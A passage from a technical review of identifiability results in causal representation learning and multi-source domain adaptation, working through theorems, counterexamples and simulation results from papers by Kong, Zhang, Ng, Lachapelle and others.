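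The digit example also does not quite satisfy the theorems, which require a positive density. The angles within a domain would have to spread around a typical value instead of all being exactly the same.

### Recovering the changing variables

The first theorem establishes that the changing variables are component-wise identifiable. It assumes that the latent variables have smooth, positive densities and are independent of one another within each domain. It also requires sufficient change, defined using the first and second derivatives of each changing variable's log-density. With n_s changing variables, these derivatives form a list of 2n_s numbers for each domain. Subtracting a base domain's list from the lists of 2n_s other domains must give linearly independent lists, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires 2n_s + 1 domains in total.

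For example, suppose the lamp's brightness L is the only changing variable and is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The two derivatives are −(L − μ)/σ² and −1/σ². Let the base domain have mean 0 and variance 1. A domain with mean 1 and variance 1 differs from it by (1, 0), and one with mean 0 and variance 4 differs by (0.75L, 0.75). Neither difference is a multiple of the other, so these three domains are enough. If the third domain instead had mean 2 and variance 1, its difference would be (2, 0) and the condition would fail. Adding more domains with variance 1 would not help, because their differences would also be multiples of (1, 0).

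The proof compares the true latent variables z with the estimates ẑ. Both generate the same pictures, so an invertible function links them. If q is a log-density and J is the matrix of derivatives ∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ, then in every domain

Σᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ, u) + log |det J| = Σₖ q̂ₖ(ẑₖ, u)

Each term on the right contains only one estimate, so differentiating with respect to two different estimates, ẑₖ and ẑₗ, makes the right-hand side zero. The next step is to subtract the base domain's equation. The term with J cancels because all domains share the same mixing function, and the invariant variables cancel because their densities are the same. This leaves

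Σ [Δqᵢ″ (∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ) + Δqᵢ′ ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑₖ∂ẑₗ] = 0

where the sum covers only the changing variables and Δ is the difference from the base domain. There are 2n_s unknowns and 2n_s such equations, and sufficient change guarantees that the only solution is zero. No changing variable can therefore depend on two estimates. The one estimate it does depend on must come from the changing block, since a function of a variable with a constant distribution also has a constant distribution.

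Minimal change reduces the number of domains required. If all n latent variables could change, the same argument would need 2n + 1 domains. For one image dataset, Kong and colleagues used 64 latent variables and let four of them change, which lowers the requirement from 129 domains to nine. However, that dataset has only four domains, so the theorem doesn't cover this application.

### Does the invariant block stay clean?

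Under the second theorem, the invariant block is identifiable as a whole. The theorem's main condition, called domain variability, requires certain sets of latent states to differ in probability between at least two domains. In the ball example, this applies to every set of scenes whose definition depends on the lamp's brightness and that has nonzero probability in every domain.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an output in the learned invariant block depended on brightness. Some range of its values would then correspond to a set of scenes whose definition involves brightness. This set would have different probabilities in two domains, so the output's distribution would differ between them, contradicting the model's requirement that it be the same in every domain.

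Kong and colleagues argue that exceptions to the condition are very unlikely when there are many sufficiently different domains. But if the two blocks are independent within each domain, there is always an exception. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Take all the scenes in which the ball is on the left and the lamp is dimmer than some fixed level, together with those in which the ball is on the right and the lamp is at least that bright. The probability of this set is

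½ P(dim) + ½ P(bright) = ½

in every domain, however much the lamps differ. The condition therefore contradicts the model's own independence assumption.

The conclusion can also fail. Suppose the ball's two coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and an encoder returns the brightness L correctly but rotates the coordinates by L radians. For any given brightness, the rotated coordinates are still independent standard normal variables, so they are independent of L and have the same distribution in every domain. A decoder can use L to undo the rotation, so the model reproduces every picture. Yet the supposedly invariant outputs change when someone adjusts the lamp without moving the ball, and adding more domains would never reveal this.

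The example also works for other distributions, because one can first transform each coordinate to make it normal. It requires at least two invariant variables, since a single variable cannot be rotated within its own block. The first theorem is unaffected, because the encoder still recovers the brightness. The flaw in the second theorem matters for later work, since several papers reuse the domain variability condition. One of them, *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025), allows the distribution of the content to depend on the label but not on the domain.

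### Independence within each domain

Kong and colleagues can count changed variables instead of changed mechanisms because they assume that the latent variables are independent within each domain. This assumption rules out causal links among the variables, as Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge for their own version of it. The variables may still be related across domains. For example, photo studios with brighter lamps may also have sharper cameras, as long as brightness and sharpness are unrelated within each studio.

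Many plausible latent variables violate the assumption, including altitude and temperature in the weather station example. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* that the blocks often depend on each other too. For instance, an object's illumination depends on its shape, and some biological variation depends on a cell's state. Latent variables that cause one another require different methods.

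### The test on synthetic data

Kong and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with two invariant and two changing variables. All four were normally distributed, and the mixing function was a two-layer neural network. The means and variance of the changing variables differed randomly between domains. The scores below are averages over three runs:

| Domains | MCC for the changing variables | R² for the invariant block |
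|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The theorem requires five domains here, but both scores kept improving up to seven. This is unsurprising because the theorem assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

The MCC is weaker evidence of component-wise recovery than it looks. The paper describes the two changing variables as having equal variances within each domain. If the simulation followed this description, the sufficient change condition failed, because the second derivatives of the two log-densities were always equal. Rotating the two variables by a fixed angle would then have fitted the data equally well. For two uncorrelated variables with equal variance, a rotation by a random angle gives an MCC of 0.90 on average, about the same as the 0.91 with nine domains. However, Kong and colleagues' scatter plots for nine domains show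 each estimate following one true variable, which suggests that the method can separate the variables in at least some runs.

The results are better evidence that the method separates the two blocks. An R² of 0.85 also suggests that the trained encoder did not rotate the invariant variables by widely varying angles. If it had, a regression could not have recovered them from the invariant outputs alone. Neural networks may tend to find the simpler of the solutions that the theory permits, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

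### Getting by with fewer domains

A learner needs fewer domains if it recovers the changing variables only as a block. Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, lower the requirement from 2n_s + 1 domains to n_s + 1, or from nine to five when four variables change. Their proof differentiates the earlier equation only once, with respect to an estimate ẑₖ in the invariant block. Subtracting the base domain then leaves

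Σ Δqᵢ′ ∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ = 0

This equation has only n_s unknowns, so n_s sufficiently different equations force them all to be zero. The changing variables then depend only on the estimates in the changing block. Second derivatives no longer matter, so changes in the mean can be enough. For the lamp, two domains with different average brightness would suffice. But if the lamp's colour also changed, the estimates might mix colour with brightness.

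In simulations with two changing variables, Li, Cai and colleagues measured how accurately the estimated block predicted the true one. The error was about 0.13 with two domains and below 0.07 in every other setting. This fits the theory, which requires three domains.

Sparse mixing can also reduce the number of domains needed. Li, Fan and colleagues consider two separate groups of measurements. If *a* latent variables affect the first group but not the second, 2*a* + 1 sufficiently different domains are enough to recover each of those variables individually. None of the latent variables has to be invariant. But if every latent variable affects every measurement, the requirement returns to 2*n* + 1.

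In one simulation, this method reached an MCC of 0.953 with two domains, compared with 0.869 for Kong and colleagues' method. With eight domains, the scores were 0.971 and 0.959, so sparsity helped most when there were few domains. But the theorem requires at least three domains even when a is 1, so it does not explain the good result with two. On a stricter score, which penalises estimates that mix several true variables, this method reached only 0.586 with two domains, and Kong and colleagues' method reached 0.306.

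Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains*, go further and state a result for as few as two domains. They require independence only between the content and style blocks, so variables within a block may depend on one another. They also don't assume that the size of each block is known. A learner that allows too many style variables could put the whole image into the style block and return a constant as the content. To prevent this, they minimise the number of style variables the encoder uses.

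The two-domain result is too strong. Its proof assumes that if the learned style is independent of the content, then the encoder does not use the content to compute the style. A rotation gives a counterexample. Suppose there are three independent style variables with variance 1, and two domains that differ only in their means. An encoder can rotate the style around the line through the two means by an angle that depends on the ball's position. Both distributions stay the same and the output is independent of the position, even though the encoder used the position to compute it. Li, Cai and colleagues' theorem would require four domains in this case.

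### Stronger ways to isolate the invariant block

Matched data can rule out the rotation. If two pictures show the ball in the same place under different lamps, a learner can require the invariant outputs to be equal for both, and the rotated coordinates fail this test. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' earlier result on content and style relies on such pairs. *SplitJEPA* (2026) uses matched robot trajectories that share a cube-pushing task but differ in execution and surroundings. It proves that the invariant and changing blocks can be recovered, each up to a rotation or reflection within the block, without training a decoder to reconstruct the observations. But matched data are often unavailable, as Timilsina and colleagues note for single-cell measurements and medical images.

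Another solution is to restrict the mixing function. *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances* (Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang, 2023) mostly assumes that it is a polynomial and requires the decoder to be one too. The estimates are then linear mixtures of the true variables plus a constant, so an encoder can't rotate the position by an angle that depends on brightness. It could still return position plus a multiple of brightness, but the distribution of this sum would normally change when the lamps change.

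This approach allows the latent variables to be dependent, but in their causal models, Ahuja and colleagues require every direct effect of a changing variable to belong to the changing block. They also study weaker kinds of invariance, such as requiring only that each invariant variable's minimum and maximum stay the same. The number of domains can be large. When each domain changes the noise of a random pair of variables, their formula gives about 1,000 domains for a 95% chance of success with ten latent variables.

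*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) uses a factor model, in which the observations are linear in the latent variables, and requires the invariant factors only to be uncorrelated with the changing ones. Without measurement noise, the invariant factors are identifiable up to one invertible transformation shared by all domains. The changing factors are identifiable only up to a different transformation in each domain, so their values cannot be compared directly across domains.

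Timilsina and colleagues allow a nonlinear mixing function and dependent blocks, but they assume that small changes in content and small changes in style move the data in perpendicular directions. This excludes the rotation example, because changing L while keeping the rotated coordinates fixed would also move the ball, and the resulting change in the picture would not be perpendicular to the changes caused by moving the ball alone. However, their proof uses this assumption only to recover the style. It relies on the domain variability condition to recover the content, so it does not establish that perpendicularity is enough in general.

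Whether the assumption is realistic depends on the scene. If the lamp multiplies every pixel by the same factor, the effects of changing the lamp and moving the ball are perpendicular exactly when the movement leaves the sum of the squared pixel values unchanged. This is plausible for a ball that rolls sideways across a plain background, but not for a bright ball that rolls towards the camera and fills more of the picture. Timilsina and colleagues show that if the directions are only approximately perpendicular, the learned style may contain traces of content, and they give an upper limit on this dependence.

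## How can latent variables that cause one another be recovered?

Dividing the latent variables into a changing and an unchanging block worked only because they were independent within each domain, which altitude and temperature are not. A more general model gives every latent variable its own mechanism and lets any of the mechanisms change:

X = g(Z), Zᵢ = fᵢ(Paᵢ, εᵢ; θᵢ)

Here εᵢ is the noise, and θᵢ holds the values that specify the mechanism of Zᵢ in a given domain. For the earlier temperature formula, T = 15 − 6A + U, these are 15, −6 and the standard deviation of U. Modularity is represented by giving each mechanism its own θᵢ, so the θ for temperature can change while the θ for altitude stays the same. As before, the learner sees only the pictures and which domain each came from, and all domains share the mixing function g.

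Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* that, even when the functions and the kinds of change in this model are unrestricted, a learner can recover an undirected version of the causal graph. It can also recover the latent variables, though they may still be mixed with some of their neighbours.

### Markov networks

In a Markov network, a link joins two variables if they remain dependent when all the others are fixed. If altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snow depth (A → T → S), the network is A – T – S. It has no link between altitude and snow depth, which are independent given temperature.

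Under a weak form of faithfulness, the Markov network is the same as the moralised graph. The moralised graph is the causal graph with a link added between any two variables that directly affect the same third variable, and with the arrowheads removed. The link is needed because conditioning on a common effect makes its causes dependent. For example, if altitude and latitude both affect temperature, a high station with a mild temperature is probably near the equator.

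Two variables have no link exactly when the second derivative of the log-density with respect to both is zero. This allows Zhang and colleagues to extend the proof for independent latent variables. They take two estimates, ẑₖ and ẑₗ, that have no link in the learned network, differentiate the log-density with respect to both, and subtract the base domain. This leaves

Σᵢ [Δqᵢᵢ (∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ) + Δqᵢ ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑₖ∂ẑₗ] + Σ Δqᵢⱼ [(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zⱼ/∂ẑₗ) + (∂zⱼ/∂ẑₖ)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑₗ)] = 0

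where q is the true log-density, its subscripts denote derivatives, and Δ is the difference from the base domain. The second sum covers the linked pairs of true variables. There are two unknowns for each variable and one for each link, so the theorem requires

2n + (number of links) + 1

domains that meet a sufficient change condition. The weather example needs 6 + 2 + 1 = 9 domains. Ten variables in a chain need 30, and ten variables that are all linked to one another need 66.

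Each equation comes from a pair of estimated latent variables with no link between them. A learned model that links every pair gives no equations, and it can fit the data with scrambled latent variables. To exclude such models, Zhang and colleagues choose the network with the fewest links among those that fit every domain. They prove that this network matches the true one, apart from the order of the variables.

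### What the fewest links can and cannot rule out

Suppose an encoder returns altitude (A) and snow depth correctly but replaces temperature (T) with T + A. Snow depth depends on T, and recovering T from T + A requires subtracting A, so altitude helps predict snow depth even when T + A is known. The learned network therefore needs a third link, between altitude and snow depth. The learner rejects this encoder because the correct variables need only two links.

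Replacing altitude (A) with A + T, where T is temperature, adds no links. When temperature is fixed, A + T is altitude plus a constant, so it is still independent of snow depth (S). For the same reason, the encoder can replace S with S + T. The learner therefore recovers temperature without mixing in the other variables, but may mix temperature into both altitude and snow depth.

In general, a learned variable may depend on the true variable and on that variable's intimate neighbours, which are the neighbours linked to all its other neighbours. Temperature has none, because its two neighbours, altitude and snow, are not linked to each other. Altitude and snow each have only one neighbour, temperature, so it counts as intimate.

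A larger graph can be easier to recover than a smaller one. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the theorem recovers five of six latent variables individually. But if altitude and latitude both affect temperature and there are no other variables, all three are linked, and the theorem doesn't separate any of them.

This kind of sparsity differs from sparse mechanism shift because it limits the links among variables, not the number of mechanisms that change. The proof does not require the θ's to change independently, and all the mechanisms may change in every domain. In fact, as in some theorems for independent variables, sufficient change fails if one mechanism, such as the one for snow, is the same everywhere. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the case where only some causal relations change.

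If the true latent variables cause one another and the theorem's conditions hold, methods that assume the latent variables are independent within each domain cannot reproduce all the domains, although some set of independent variables can always reproduce a single domain.

In simulations with four latent variables, Zhang and colleagues' method recovered the causal structure, and most of the estimated variables each closely followed one true variable. However, the method penalised arrows in the causal graph instead of links in the Markov network, because links are harder to penalise during training. The simulations therefore tested an approximation of the theorem's rule.

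### Finding the direction of the arrows

The network A – T – S does not determine the direction of either arrow. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) shows that the directions can be determined by assuming that each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise.

If S = h(T) + ε, the only part of the log-density that contains S is

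−(S − h(T))² / 2σ²

The second derivative of the log density with respect to S is the constant −1/σ², so its derivative with respect to any variable is zero. The corresponding derivatives for temperature are generally not zero, because T also appears inside h. The learner therefore identifies snow as a variable with no effects, records its links as incoming arrows, sets it aside and repeats the procedure on the remaining variables.

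The method recovers the whole causal graph, but it needs more domains. The weather example needs at least 14 by Ng and colleagues' formula, compared with nine for the Markov network. The method also fails if all the functions are linear in every domain, because the third derivatives are then zero for every variable. A second theorem allows the spread of the noise to depend on the direct causes.

What remains is the ambiguity that Jin and Syrgkanis found for soft interventions. Each variable may be blended with its surrounding parents, meaning direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. The table shows which true variables each estimate may contain besides its own:

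| Causal graph | Variable | Zhang and colleagues | Ng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → T → S | Altitude | Temperature | None |
| A → T → S | Temperature | None | None |
| A → T → S | Snow depth | Temperature | Temperature |
| A → T ← L | Altitude | Temperature, latitude | None |
| A → T ← L | Latitude | Temperature, altitude | None |
| A → T ← L | Temperature | Altitude, latitude | Altitude, latitude |

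With an unrestricted mixing function, the theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis requires each intervention to change one mechanism and the learner to know which domains share a target. Ng and colleagues require neither condition, but they need the restriction on the noise.

### What stronger interventions buy

Perfect interventions on single variables separate the latent variables that remain blended. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* proves this for any number of latent variables, given two different perfect interventions on each. Each intervention must leave all other mechanisms unchanged, an assumption the paper connects to sparse mechanism shift.

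The proof compares the densities of the same picture in two domains. Suppose that two experiments make temperature independent of altitude. The first draws it from a normal distribution with mean 10, and the second from one with mean 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution of altitude, the snow mechanism and the mixing function are the same in both, so they cancel when one density is divided by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is

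[(T − 10)² − (T − 12)²]/2 = 2T − 22

The learner can compute this ratio from the two distributions of pictures, so it can recover temperature up to an invertible function. If the second experiment had also changed the snow mechanism, the ratio would depend on snow depth as well. Modularity and minimal change are both essential here, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

The calculation also shows why soft interventions are weaker. If the experiments only changed how fast temperature falls with altitude, the ratio would contain both T and A, so the learner could no longer read off temperature alone.

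With n variables, the theorem requires 2n domains, or six for the weather example. The learner can then recover the causal graph and each variable individually. It must know which domains form a pair, but not which variable each pair of interventions targets. Ng and colleagues prove that, for single-variable interventions, knowing which domains share a target is equivalent to knowing the targets up to the order of the variables, so the theorem assumes more knowledge of the targets than the paper's title suggests.

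Two latent variables can be recovered from one perfect intervention on each and a domain known to have no intervention. The theorem also assumes that the original and altered mechanisms do not happen to match in a special way, because otherwise the learner might mistake an intervention on the cause for one on the effect. The paper tested this case on 50 simulated systems. In most of them, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets fitted new data best, and only that model reliably recovered the latent variables.

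### Sparse effects of actions and of the past

Time series offer another way to recover the variables. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) describe a camera filming a tree, a robot and a ball while someone steers the robot. The latent variables are the positions of the three objects. Each depends on a few past positions, and the steering directly affects only the robot. The method fits a model to the images and recorded actions while penalising arrows from actions and past positions to present positions.

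The reason this can work is that blending variables usually adds arrows. Let H be a table of second derivatives of the log-density, with one row for each latent variable and one column for each action. An entry is zero if the action does not affect the variable. The corresponding table for the learned variables is

Ĥ = JᵀH

where J contains the derivatives of the true variables with respect to the learned ones. If each learned variable mixes many true ones, multiplying by Jᵀ tends to fill in the zeros of H. A model with few arrows therefore has to keep the variables mostly separate.

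*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López et al., 2024) shows that, when the actions have sufficiently varied effects, the estimate of one latent variable may contain a second only if every action that affects the first also affects the second. For example, suppose one button moves the robot and the ball, another moves the ball and a lamp, and a third moves the robot and the lamp. For any two objects, some button moves the first but not the second. All three can therefore be recovered individually, even though no button moves just one object.

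The meaning of an arrow depends on where it starts. If the "action" is an intervention label, an arrow from it to a variable means the intervention changes that variable's mechanism. Using fewer such arrows means assuming that fewer mechanisms change, an assumption called sparse mechanism shift. An arrow from a past position to a present one is a causal link, which can exist even if no mechanism ever changes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* groups this work with that of Zhang and colleagues because both penalise estimated edges. This grouping describes the training objectives fairly, but it combines two different assumptions about the world.

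Counting the wrong arrows can also favour the wrong variables. Lachapelle and colleagues give a general counterexample, of which the following is a simple case. Two balls influence each other's next position, with equal and independent normal noise:

z₁(next) = 0.5z₁ + 0.3z₂ + noise, z₂(next) = 0.3z₁ + 0.5z₂ + noise

The sum of the positions depends only on its own past, with coefficient 0.8, and so does the difference, with coefficient 0.2. Describing the system by the sum and difference therefore takes two arrows from past to present, while the true description, which uses the positions themselves, takes four. An action that pushes only the first ball adds one arrow to the true description and two to the other, so the true description still has more arrows in total, five against four. A learner that minimised only the arrows from the action would reject the sum and difference. The theorem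 for arrows from the past excludes this case by requiring the past to influence the present in more varied ways than a fixed linear rule allows.

Both papers assume that latent variables affect one another only across time steps. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the steps are short enough, because causes take time to act. But in a dataset of monthly averages, for example, many effects will occur within a single step. The theorems also do not apply directly to still pictures of variables that affect one another, such as altitude and temperature.

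### Exchangeable mechanisms

Reizinger and colleagues use exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations carries no information, to explain why multiple domains help. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a parameter at random and then drawn every observation independently, given that parameter. Each domain corresponds to one draw of the parameter.

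A causal version of the theorem, by Siyuan Guo and colleagues, gives a condition under which this parameter splits into two independent parts, one for the cause X and one for the mechanism that produces the effect Y. The condition is that once the first n values of X are known, the corresponding values of Y do not help to predict the next X. Suppose X is the altitude and Y the temperature at weather stations in one country. If the altitudes of the first ten stations are known, their temperatures should not help to predict the altitude of the eleventh. But the ten altitudes generally do help to predict the eleventh temperature, even if the first ten temperatures are known, because they give more information about how high the country is.

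This gives another way to test for independent change when the variables are measured. The original theorem covers a cause and an effect that each have two possible values. Reizinger and colleagues prove that the causal direction can be identified even if only one of the two parameters varies across domains.

The framework also applies to an existing method for latent variables that cause one another. In this method, variation in the noise identifies the noise terms, and variation in the functions identifies the causal variables and their graph. The method requires a domain in which a variable's direct causes have no influence on it, so one of the changes has to resemble a perfect intervention. The framework shows what these results have in common, but recovering the latent variables still requires enough variation of the right kind.

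### Finding only the mechanisms that changed

A learner needs much less data if it only has to identify which mechanisms changed. *Identifying General Mechanism Shifts in Linear Causal Representations* (Chen, Bello and colleagues, 2024) does this with as few as two domains, however many latent variables there are. A domain may alter any number of mechanisms and may add, remove or reverse arrows.

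The method assumes that both the mechanisms and the mixing function are linear. It works in three steps:

1. In each domain, recover the noise terms with linear independent component analysis. This works if at most one of them is normally distributed, though their order and signs remain unknown.
2. Match the noise terms across domains by the shapes of their distributions. These must differ from one another but stay the same across domains, apart from scale.
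3. Compare the formulas that compute each noise term from the measurements. If the formula is the same in both domains, apart from its sign, the mechanism has not changed.

In the temperature example, U = T − 15 + 6A. If temperature fell by seven degrees per kilometre in the second domain, the formula would be T − 15 + 7A. Because the mixing function is the same, the formula for U in terms of the measurements would also change. (The noise would have to be non-normal for the first step to work.)

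The learner finds that the mechanism with a particular noise term has changed, but it never recovers T or A, and someone still has to work out what that mechanism represents. The method can therefore narrow the search for what differs between two datasets, but it can't replace a causal representation. It doesn't rely on sparse mechanism shift, since it would work even if every mechanism changed.

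### Mechanisms that change gradually

All of these methods treat data as coming from separate domains, but many mechanisms change gradually. For example, a car's dynamics change as it enters a bend. Fan, Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *TRACE*, represent intermediate mechanisms as weighted averages of a few pure ones, such as driving straight and turning steadily. If θ⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the parameters of pure regime k, the parameters at time t are

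θₜ = Σ αₖ(t) θ⁽ᵏ⁾

where the weights αₖ(t) are not negative and add up to 1. The method first learns an encoder and a separate model of each pure regime from labelled data. It then estimates the weights during unlabelled transitions by comparing the latent state with what each regime predicts. For instance, if driving straight predicts a sideways speed of 0 metres per second and turning predicts 4, an observed speed of 1 suggests a weight of 0.25 on turning. Averaging over neighbouring time steps reduces the noise.

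Fan and colleagues prove that the latent variables are component-wise identifiable if the regimes differ enough. They also bound the error in the weights, which grows when the regimes have similar effects. With d latent variables, the theory covers up to d + 1 regimes.

In simulations with eight latent variables and five regimes, the estimated weights had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones. Two versions of a method that assumes sudden switches reached 0.67 and 0.72. But correlation does not detect errors of scale. In one setting, the correlation was 0.998 even though the estimated weights were off by 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Calibration reduced this error to 0.03, but it requires knowing the true weights at some points, such as the start and end of a transition.

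The mechanism was easier to recover than the weights. With seven regimes active at once, the correlation for the weights fell to between 0.46 and 0.78, depending on how complicated the transition was, while the correlation for the resulting causal strengths stayed above 0.99. Different sets of weights can produce nearly the same mechanism, so a learner may recover how the system currently behaves without identifying which mixture of regimes produced that behavior.

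This model restricts the form of change instead of the number of altered mechanisms. A single set of weights applies to the whole system, so only a few numbers are needed to describe a transition, but every mechanism that differs between the pure regimes changes at the same time and cannot change independently. The model also requires labelled examples of each pure regime, which may not exist for a system that is always in transition.

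### Comparing the methods

All the latent-variable methods below assume an invertible mixing function that stays the same across domains. Reizinger and colleagues' result is for measured variables.

| Source | Main assumptions | Data needed | What can be identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Unrestricted mechanisms; fewest links | 2n + number of links + 1 sufficiently different domains | Markov network; variables up to intimate neighbours |
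| Ng and colleagues | Normal noise; functions not all linear | More domains than for the Markov network | Causal graph; variables up to surrounding parents |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Soft interventions on single variables | Domains grouped by target | Causal graph; variables up to surrounding parents |
| *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* | Perfect interventions on single variables | Two domains per variable, with known pairs | Causal graph; each variable separately |
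| Lachapelle and colleagues | No effects within a time step; fewest arrows | Recorded actions or time series with varied effects | Arrows from actions or the past; some variables may stay blended |
| Reizinger and colleagues | Independent parameters for cause and mechanism | Domains in which at least one parameter varies | Causal direction between two measured variables |
| Chen and colleagues | Linear system; noise terms with distinct, mostly non-normal shapes | Two domains | Which mechanisms changed |
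| Fan and colleagues | Intermediate mechanisms are averages of pure ones | Labelled data from each pure regime | Each variable separately; approximate weights over time |

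## When does a learned representation transfer to a new domain?

One reason to recover latent variables is to make predictions where nobody has labelled the data. For example, a hospital may have thousands of unlabelled scans while other hospitals have labelled theirs. Unsupervised domain adaptation predicts labels in such a target domain using labelled data from one or more source domains and unlabelled data from the target. The data give the joint distribution of images X and labels Y in each source domain, but only P(X) in the target. Infinitely many joint distributions fit the same P(X), so every method must assume something about how the target differs from the sources.

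### Three kinds of shift

Li, Cai and colleagues list three common assumptions:

| Type of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) |
| Target shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) |
| Conditional shift | P(X \| Y) | P(Y) |

Which mechanism changes under covariate, target or conditional shift depends on the causal direction. If X causes Y, covariate shift means that only P(X), the distribution of the cause, changed. If Y causes X, as a disease causes symptoms, the mechanisms are P(Y), which changes under target shift, and P(X | Y), which changes under conditional shift. Covariate shift would then be a coincidence, because both mechanisms would normally have to change in a way that left P(Y | X) the same.

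*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Ng, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends these definitions to latent variables by including the label in the latent causal graph. Changes are then limited to the label's direct causes under covariate shift, to the label itself under target shift, and to its direct effects under conditional shift.

*Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2022) argues that the covariate shift assumption is often wrong for images, because changing the hue of every picture changes P(X) but not P(Y). This argument is weak, since P(Y | X) could still be the same for each picture. For example, a sketch of a horse shows a horse in any domain. The bigger problem is that photographs provide little information about P(Y | X) for sketches, so the assumption can hold without helping a representation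 transfer.

### One set of fevers, several explanations

Suppose that half the patients at a clinic have flu (Y = 1), and that 80% of those with flu and 30% of the others have a fever (X = 1). At a second clinic, 60% of patients have a fever, but nobody has diagnosed them. If only the share of patients with flu, p, has changed, then

0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6

so p = 0.6. The probability that a patient with a fever has flu is then 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.8.

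But perhaps half the patients still have flu, and a new strain gives 90% of them a fever. The overall share with a fever is again 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6, but the probability of flu given a fever is now 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75. Covariate shift gives a third answer, because it keeps the first clinic's P(Y | X):

| Assumption | Share with flu | Flu, given fever | Flu, given no fever |
|---|---|---|---|
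| Target shift | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Conditional shift, through a new strain | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Covariate shift | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

All three explanations fit the second clinic's data exactly, so the answer depends on which assumption is made. Sparse mechanism shift doesn't distinguish between the first two, since each changes only one number in one mechanism. Conditional shift also needs a further restriction to give a definite answer. If the fever rate among patients without flu could change too, the probability of flu given a fever could be anything from 0.17 to 0.83.

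Every variable in this example is observed. A learner whose encoder recovered every latent variable perfectly would face the same problem, so identifiability alone does not guarantee transfer.

More detailed data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Suppose the clinics record whether each patient has no fever, a mild fever or a high fever. At the first clinic, these occur in 20%, 30% and 50% of patients with flu, and in 60%, 30% and 10% of patients without it. Under target shift, the same rates hold at the second clinic, so 30% of its patients have a mild fever, however many have flu. If 40% have a mild fever, the target shift assumption is false.

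All three assumptions in the table lead to the same yes-or-no diagnosis, which is flu if the patient has a fever and not otherwise. A method can therefore classify accurately under a false assumption, although its probabilities will be wrong. Benchmarks usually report only accuracy, so a high score doesn't show that the method's assumption is true.

### How iMSDA labels pictures from a new domain

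Kong and colleagues built a method called iMSDA on their division of the latent variables into invariant content and changing style. They assume that the label depends only on the content z_c and the generic style z̃_s, and that its distribution is the same everywhere. This is a form of conditional shift. The method works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder and a decoder on pictures from all domains, including the target, to estimate content and style.
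2. Learn a monotonic function for each domain that turns generic style into that domain's style, and invert it to recover the generic style.
3. Train a classifier on the content and generic style, using labels from the source domains.
4. Apply the classifier to the target domain.

Many other methods learn a representation that has the same distribution in every domain. Using generic style keeps information that these methods would discard. For example, suppose malignant moles are always darker than benign ones and make up 20% of the moles at each of two clinics, but one clinic's camera darkens every picture. A brightness threshold from one clinic would fail at the other. But the darkest 20% of moles are malignant at both, and generic style preserves this ranking.

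In the same example, a change in the label distribution can cause errors. At a specialist clinic where 40% of moles are malignant, a rule that picks out the darkest 20% would miss at least half of the malignant ones.

Transfer also requires the encoder to recover the content cleanly, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. In the earlier counterexample, an encoder rotated the ball's position by an angle that depended on the lamp's brightness. The same content and generic style would then have different encoded positions in domains with different lamps, so a classifier that worked in one domain could fail in another. Training with labels from several source domains would discourage this, because no single classifier would fit them all, but the theorem doesn't use labels.

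### Where the accuracy comes from

Kong and colleagues tested iMSDA on two standard image collections. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles. Each style in turn served as the unlabelled target, with the other three as sources. The table gives the average accuracy for the full method, for versions with parts of the training objective removed, and for the best earlier method in each comparison:

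| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 91.25% | 74.11% |
| iMSDA, classification loss only | 82.11% | 67.20% |
| iMSDA, adding a reward for confident target predictions | 92.01% | 75.77% |
| Full iMSDA, adding the latent-variable model | 93.48% | 76.19% |

The full method was the most accurate on average, and its lead was particularly large on sketches (89.2% against 85.5%). But most of the improvement over the classification loss came from rewarding confident predictions, which the learner can make without separating content from style. Even without the latent-variable model, the method beat the best earlier one on both collections. Fitting that model added about 1.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home.

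A classifier can also be perfectly confident and wrong, for example if it labels every 1 in the target domain as a 9 and every 9 as a 1. The loss helps when the classifier is already right about most target pictures and can extend those predictions to similar ones.

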